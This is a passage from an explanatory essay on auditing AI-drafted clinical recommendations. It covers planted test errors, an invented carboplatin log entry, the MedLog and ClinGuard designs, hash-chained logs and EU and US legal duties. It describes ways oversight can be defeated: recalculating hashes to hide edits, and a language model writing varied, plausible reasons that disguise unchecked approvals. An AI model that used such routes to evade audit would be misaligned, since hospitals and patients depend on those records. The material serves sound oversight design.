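How the hospital plants errors affects the detection rate it measures. In both trials of ChatGPT advice, physicians who received planted errors had them in half of their cases. Reviewers who meet one error in 50 drafts may search less carefully, so a test with many errors could overstate the detection rate. Scattering a few errors among ordinary work, after a long run of correct drafts, would be more realistic. The drafts with planted errors should concern fictional patients, and the software must block them from reaching the pharmacy even if every reviewer approves them.

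A single overall rate can also hide how often reviewers miss a dangerous error. Participants in the *Opioid Room of Horrors* dealt correctly with a median of six of the eight problems, yet only 55% noticed a documented allergy. A test of how well people review AI drafts should therefore report each type of error separately. It should include omissions, such as a missing blood test, as well as correct drafts, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

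The same method can test whether blinding is worth the extra time. The hospital would give some pharmacists a flawed dose already marked as approved by the oncologist and ask others to calculate the dose from the record. If both groups caught the error equally often, the hospital could use the quicker, unblinded check. If the first group missed many more errors, the hospital would know that a pharmacist's sign-off on an already approved dose adds less protection than it appears to.

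## What the audit log must record

A pharmacist's sign-off on a chemotherapy dose may take up one line in a database. If the patient later develops a severe infection, that line identifies who signed and when, but not which creatinine result the pharmacist used or what dose the AI had drafted. The audit log has to hold enough for someone to answer these questions months later:

- What did the AI recommend, and from which data?
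- Which criterion fired, and under which version of the threshold?
- Who reviewed the case, and when?
- What did the reviewers think before they saw the AI's output?
- What did they decide, and why?
- What happened to the patient?

Pan and colleagues want the log to contain the review, the attestation and the rationale, plus each profession's input when a team is involved. They don't specify which fields the log should have.

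### A specimen entry

The entry below is invented and concerns carboplatin, a drug that the kidneys clear. The usual dose formula adds 25 to the kidneys' filtration rate (in mL per minute), then multiplies the sum by a target exposure, here 5. For this patient, last week's creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL implies a filtration rate of about 71 and a dose of 480 mg. Today's creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL implies a rate of about 35 and a dose of 300 mg.

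| Field | Specimen entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Case 4471, coded patient number, draft completed at 08:10 | Links later messages to this draft and fixes the moment of the recommendation |
| Model and prompt | Model name and version, prompt template 14, protocol library 9 | A change to any of these can change the dose |
| Data used | Creatinine 0.8 mg/dL, result 20817, seven days old; weight 60 kg | Exposes the outdated value |
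| Relevant data not used | Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL, result 20993, reported at 07:40 | Separates an overlooked result from one that did not exist yet |
| AI output | "Carboplatin 480 mg", with the full text | A rerun may produce a different draft |
| Source cited | Hospital carboplatin protocol, version 5, section 3 | Lets an auditor open the same rule |
| Triggers | Rule set 3.2. Fired: severity, irreversibility, uncertainty (creatinine over 48 hours old), and conflict at 09:14. Checked but not fired: equity | Identifies the thresholds in force and separates a rule that did not fire from one that never ran |
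| Judgement before seeing the draft | Oncologist 480 mg at 08:31; pharmacist 300 mg at 09:14 | Shows what each person concluded independently |
| Review | Second clinician; pharmacist opened the case at 09:05, saw the draft at 09:15 and signed at 09:32 | Shows who checked, at what level and for how long |
| Decision and reason | AI dose overridden, infusion held: "Draft used last week's creatinine, which has since doubled. Repeat the test, then 300 mg if confirmed" | Gives a reason that someone can check against the data |
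| Action | Repeat creatinine 1.6 mg/dL at 11:20; 300 mg infused at 14:00 | Confirms that the decision reached the patient |
| Outcome | Day 14: blood counts low, no infection | Lets the hospital compare decisions with results |

The oncologist and the AI agree on 480 mg because both used the same old creatinine result. A log that recorded only the final decision would not show this shared mistake.

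Such an entry has to be completed in stages. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called MedLog that builds each record from a series of messages. The first is sent when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model fails. Later messages add the output, the outcome and any feedback. The paper also suggests recording how strong the link is between the output and the outcome. In the specimen entry, low blood counts are a common effect of carboplatin at any dose, so they are weak evidence of whether 300 mg was right.

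### Cases in which no trigger fired

The audit log must record every recommendation, including those that were not escalated. In the earlier batch of 1,000 recommendations, a log of only the 200 escalated ones would be enough to calculate the yield, but not the trigger rate or the capture rate.

If the log records every recommendation, the hospital can estimate the capture rate by rechecking a random 100 of the other 800. Two errors in that sample would suggest about 16 in all 800. Since the trigger caught 42 errors, the estimated capture rate would be 42 ÷ 58, or 72%. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for two errors in 100 is 0.2% to 7.0%, which corresponds to 2 to 56 missed errors and a capture rate between 43% and 96%. A hospital would need to pool several months of rechecks before relying on the figure.

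In a MedLog pilot at an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged a model called BEACON, which predicts failure of the circulation or breathing. They kept every prediction, one per patient every five minutes, which produced 223,840 records from 212 admissions. The records showed that BEACON's risk score fell as laboratory results got older. Even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average score dropped from 0.18 when the last lactate result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A physician could easily have taken the falling score as a sign of improvement. A log of alarms alone would have left out most of this evidence, because the scores were too low to raise an alarm.

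In Ho Chi Minh City, the team logged the output of a model that uses pulse sensor data to predict when tetanus will worsen. The software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so reviewers can count the false alerts from those records but not the deteriorations the model missed.

The log can cover every use of the model without storing each one in full. Noori and colleagues allow a compact record for each use and detailed traces for some, which the hospital can select at random or by risk. If the hospital selected only by risk, it would have the least detail about the errors its triggers missed, so it also needs full traces for some untriggered cases, chosen at random.

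### Versions, sources and hashes

An auditor who wants to know why the AI drafted 480 mg needs the model's version number, the prompt and the protocol library, because a change to any of them can change the answer. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) also records the exact build of the software that applied the hospital's rules, so an auditor can check whether the trigger was faulty.

The log should identify each source result by its own number, as in the specimen record, or the hospital should keep a copy of the data as they were at the time. The sample record in the ClinGuard paper refers to the patient's creatinine through a search for the most recent result, so someone who repeated that search a month later would get a newer value.

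The sample record includes a *hash* of the data, which is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text or number. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a very different one, and there is no practical way to reverse the calculation. A hash would show that the creatinine had changed, but it couldn't restore the old value.

In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose logging patient data only as hashes to protect privacy. However, plain hashes give little protection to data with few possible values. Creatinine reported to one decimal place has only 200 possible results between 0.1 and 20.0 mg/dL, so an intruder could hash all 200 and find the match. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

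Hashes are more useful for detecting tampering. In ClinGuard, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the pharmacist's dose in entry 57 from 300 mg to 480 mg, the hash of entry 57 no longer matches the copy in entry 58. A person who controls the whole system could still recalculate all the later hashes or delete the newest entries. Wu, Nagori and colleagues would therefore sign each entry digitally, regularly send the latest hash to an outside witness, and keep a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. Checking the chain takes little time, at least on a test bench, where 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second.

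Alu and Oluwadare would instead put the hashes on a ledger that several authorised institutions share. Wu, Nagori and colleagues object that within one hospital this adds cost without making the audit more trustworthy, which seems right. A shared ledger could make sense when a hospital and an insurer both need the log and neither trusts the other to run it. No method of this kind detects an entry that was false when someone wrote it.

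### AuditEvent and Provenance

Hospitals can exchange these records using FHIR, a widely used health-data standard from HL7 that has two relevant record types. An AuditEvent describes an action, for example that the pharmacist opened the draft at 09:15. A Provenance record describes where a piece of data came from, for example that the 300 mg order was based on creatinine result 20993 and replaced an AI draft.

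A hospital needs both AuditEvents and Provenance. An auditor can use AuditEvents to see who opened the draft, including the pharmacist and any colleague who changed nothing and so would not appear in Provenance. The auditor may still need Provenance to find which creatinine result the new order was based on.

Noori and colleagues map their records to AuditEvent and to W3C PROV, a general provenance standard from the web's main standards body, but acknowledge that the details of exchange between hospitals still need agreement. Neither FHIR record type has a dedicated field for the judgement a reviewer makes before seeing the AI's output. A hospital would have to add one, and another hospital's software might not recognise it.

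### Four published designs

| Design | What it records about the AI | What it records about people | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alu and Oluwadare's framework | The question, the documents retrieved and the passages behind each claim | Who asked, but not what they decided | Nobody has built it |
| Decision2Care | Each question put to the model, the patient data at that point, the probability of every option and the rule applied | No reviewers took part | Past records only |
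| ClinGuard | The rules applied and their versions, the options rejected and the verdict | Required sign-offs and the reviewer's final choice | Past and synthetic records |
| MedLog | Model, inputs, outputs and, optionally, intermediate steps | The user, any feedback and, where possible, later actions | Four live deployments |

Decision2Care, which Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, records the AI's own decisions in the most detail. It works through a case by choosing from fixed lists of options and assigns a probability to each option. For one patient, the logged probability of a blood clot in the lung was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan.

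A diagnosis takes a median of 2.2 seconds, so a reviewer can remove a test result and rerun the case. When the researchers left out two pancreatic enzyme tests, accuracy in patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, but leaving out imaging or routine blood tests made no difference. Such reruns are better evidence of what drove a decision than a written explanation, which, as Bao and colleagues point out, may omit the decisive findings. The method suits choices from a list but would be harder to apply to a free-text treatment plan, where a rerun can change both the wording and the dose.

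ClinGuard comes closest to a log of verification triggers. It checks an AI agent's proposed actions, such as sending a patient's papers to a nursing facility, against written rules. It can then approve the action, ask for a revision, or block it and escalate. Wu, Nagori and colleagues tested it by planting faults such as an invented policy number or outdated patient data. It intercepted 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in records based on real patients. But they derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so these rates may not hold for errors that arise naturally. No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests don't show how the log would look after months of routine approvals. A trial at Duke is planned.

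Of these designs, only MedLog has run in live settings, and not all four of its deployments sent AI output to treating clinicians. In Bern, treating physicians received BEACON's alerts as part of a randomised trial. In Ho Chi Minh City, the alerts went to a study clinician who wasn't treating the patients. A San Diego hospital used MedLog to record a language model that extracts data for sepsis quality reports, and a New York health system used it for a model that predicts missed appointments. None of the four deployments logged an AI treatment recommendation together with a second reviewer's decision, so none of these designs has been tested with an entry like the specimen.

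### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the organisations that use the system monitor how it operates.

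The EU AI Act requires providers (Article 19) and users such as hospitals (Article 26) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Other laws can require longer. A patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose may well sue more than six months later, so a hospital should keep the log entry for at least as long as it could face a claim.

These duties don't apply yet. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The later date applies to most medical AI, because Annex I covers products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. The earlier date may apply to emergency patient triage, which Annex III includes. A hospital should check both dates before planning around them, since the EU is also revising its medical device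 rules.

In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals and other covered organisations to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information (45 CFR 164.312(b)). This audit-control standard doesn't mention AI or list the fields a log must contain. An ordinary access log showing that the pharmacist opened the patient's record could meet it without recording the 480 mg draft.

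*Prove HIPAA AI Logging Works*, a guide from the MLflow software project, recommends four additional fields for AI: the model's identity and version, a hash of the prompt, a hash of the response, and any human override. It also advises writing a separate row for each patient whose record the prompt draws on. This is a sensible way to log access, but it isn't enough to reconstruct a clinical decision. An auditor can use the hash to confirm a draft found elsewhere but can't read the draft from it, so the hospital still has to keep the text, most naturally in the patient's record.

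### How the usual measures mislead

An *override rate* doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Suppose two pharmacists each review 100 drafts, ten of which are wrong. If one overrides the ten wrong drafts and the other overrides ten sound ones, both have an override rate of 10%.

The tetanus pilot shows how hard it is to interpret a dismissal. Clinicians ignored alerts more often in patients with the most severe disease. Noori and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have been tired of alerts, unsure what the alerts meant, or already aware of the deterioration. In one patient, the clinician dismissed or doubted five alerts that came less than six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Another 20 alerts in the same patient were false. All 25 could have looked much the same in a log when the clinician clicked, and only the later outcome showed which were false.

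An override rate near zero deserves attention too. Suppose 21% of escalated drafts are wrong, as in the earlier example, and a pharmacist catches 60% of the errors. The pharmacist should then reject about one draft in eight, and the chance of approving all of any given 40 drafts would be less than 1%. ClinGuard has a similar alarm that calls for a review when its automated checker's approval rate reaches 100% without a recent change to the rules. Such an alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove carelessness, since the AI may have improved.

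*Time to decision* depends on which timestamps the hospital subtracts. In the specimen, the pharmacist signed 82 minutes after the draft but did not open the case for the first 55, so reviewing it faster would have saved little time. A long review may include a phone call about another patient, and a very short one may mean that the pharmacist is an expert or signed without checking.

*Trigger rates by patient group* can be equal even when capture rates differ, as the equity example showed. Small patient numbers can also cause false alarms. In Bern, BEACON predicted circulatory failure less accurately for women than for men, with scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over one 18-day period, the gap widened to 0.31 and briefly set off the monitoring alarm, then shrank. Noori and colleagues think the spike probably occurred because there were few patients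 in that period.

Readers may also draw conclusions about cause from a log. Patients in Bern had a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the physicians may have noticed the same deterioration without them.

### A click is not a thought

The specimen records that the pharmacist saw the draft at 09:15 and signed at 09:32, but it can't record what the pharmacist was thinking in between. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that when people and AI work together, logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions aren't enough to comply with the Act. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. The legal claim is debatable, because the purposes in Article 12 don't mention a reviewer's reasoning. The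 practical concern is stronger, because a hospital that logs only system events will learn little about its reviewers.

Written reasons only partly show whether a reviewer checked the recommendation. Software can easily flag a reviewer who writes "dose reviewed and appropriate" 40 times in a row. But a language model can now write a different, specific-sounding reason for every case, so varied wording is weak evidence of a check. Reviewers give better evidence when they must enter something that requires part of the check, such as today's creatinine and an independently calculated dose. A colleague could still supply these, and planted errors are a more direct test of whether anyone is paying attention.

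More detailed records also intrude further on privacy. A log like the specimen contains a patient's cancer treatment and a minute-by-minute account of two employees' work. Noori and colleagues recommend access by role and let hospitals store references to clinical data instead of the data. The hospital could keep coded identifiers in the log, leave the clinical text in the patient's record, and allow only a few investigators to link the two. This protects patients reasonably well but does less for the pharmacist, whose dismissals and review times are in the log itself.

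### Overrides as evidence in a lawsuit

The field for each clinician's judgement before seeing the draft is one of the most useful for safety, but also one of the most uncomfortable for staff. In the specimen, it supports the pharmacist by showing that they reached 300 mg independently. It also preserves the oncologist's mistaken 480 mg, which the team corrected before it could harm anyone. An oncologist who expects a lawyer to read that number may wait for someone else's figure instead of recording an independent judgement.

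Logging overrides raises a similar problem. Suppose a physician disagrees with the AI in ten cases and is right in seven. If fear of a lawsuit leads the physician to accept the AI's advice in all ten, three patients benefit and seven get the wrong treatment. The log would look better, with no overruled warnings and a lower override rate. The four design papers include no measurements of whether logging changes physicians' decisions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

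The log can also protect a physician who overrides the AI for a good reason. A specific note written at the time of the decision is more convincing than a recollection two years later, particularly if the log shows that nobody has altered the note. The log can offer this protection only if the physician recorded the reason, which is another argument for asking for one whether the physician accepts or rejects the advice.

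Noori and colleagues describe keeping MedLog separate from the legal medical record. That may limit everyday access, but a court might still obtain the log. Pan and colleagues recommend classifying AI-related errors by their source, such as the interface, the data or the model, and using the results for training and repairs, not blame. A hospital can follow that policy in its own disciplinary decisions but can't bind a court to it. Staff should therefore know who can read the log, how long the hospital keeps it, and which parts could become evidence before the hospital starts using it.
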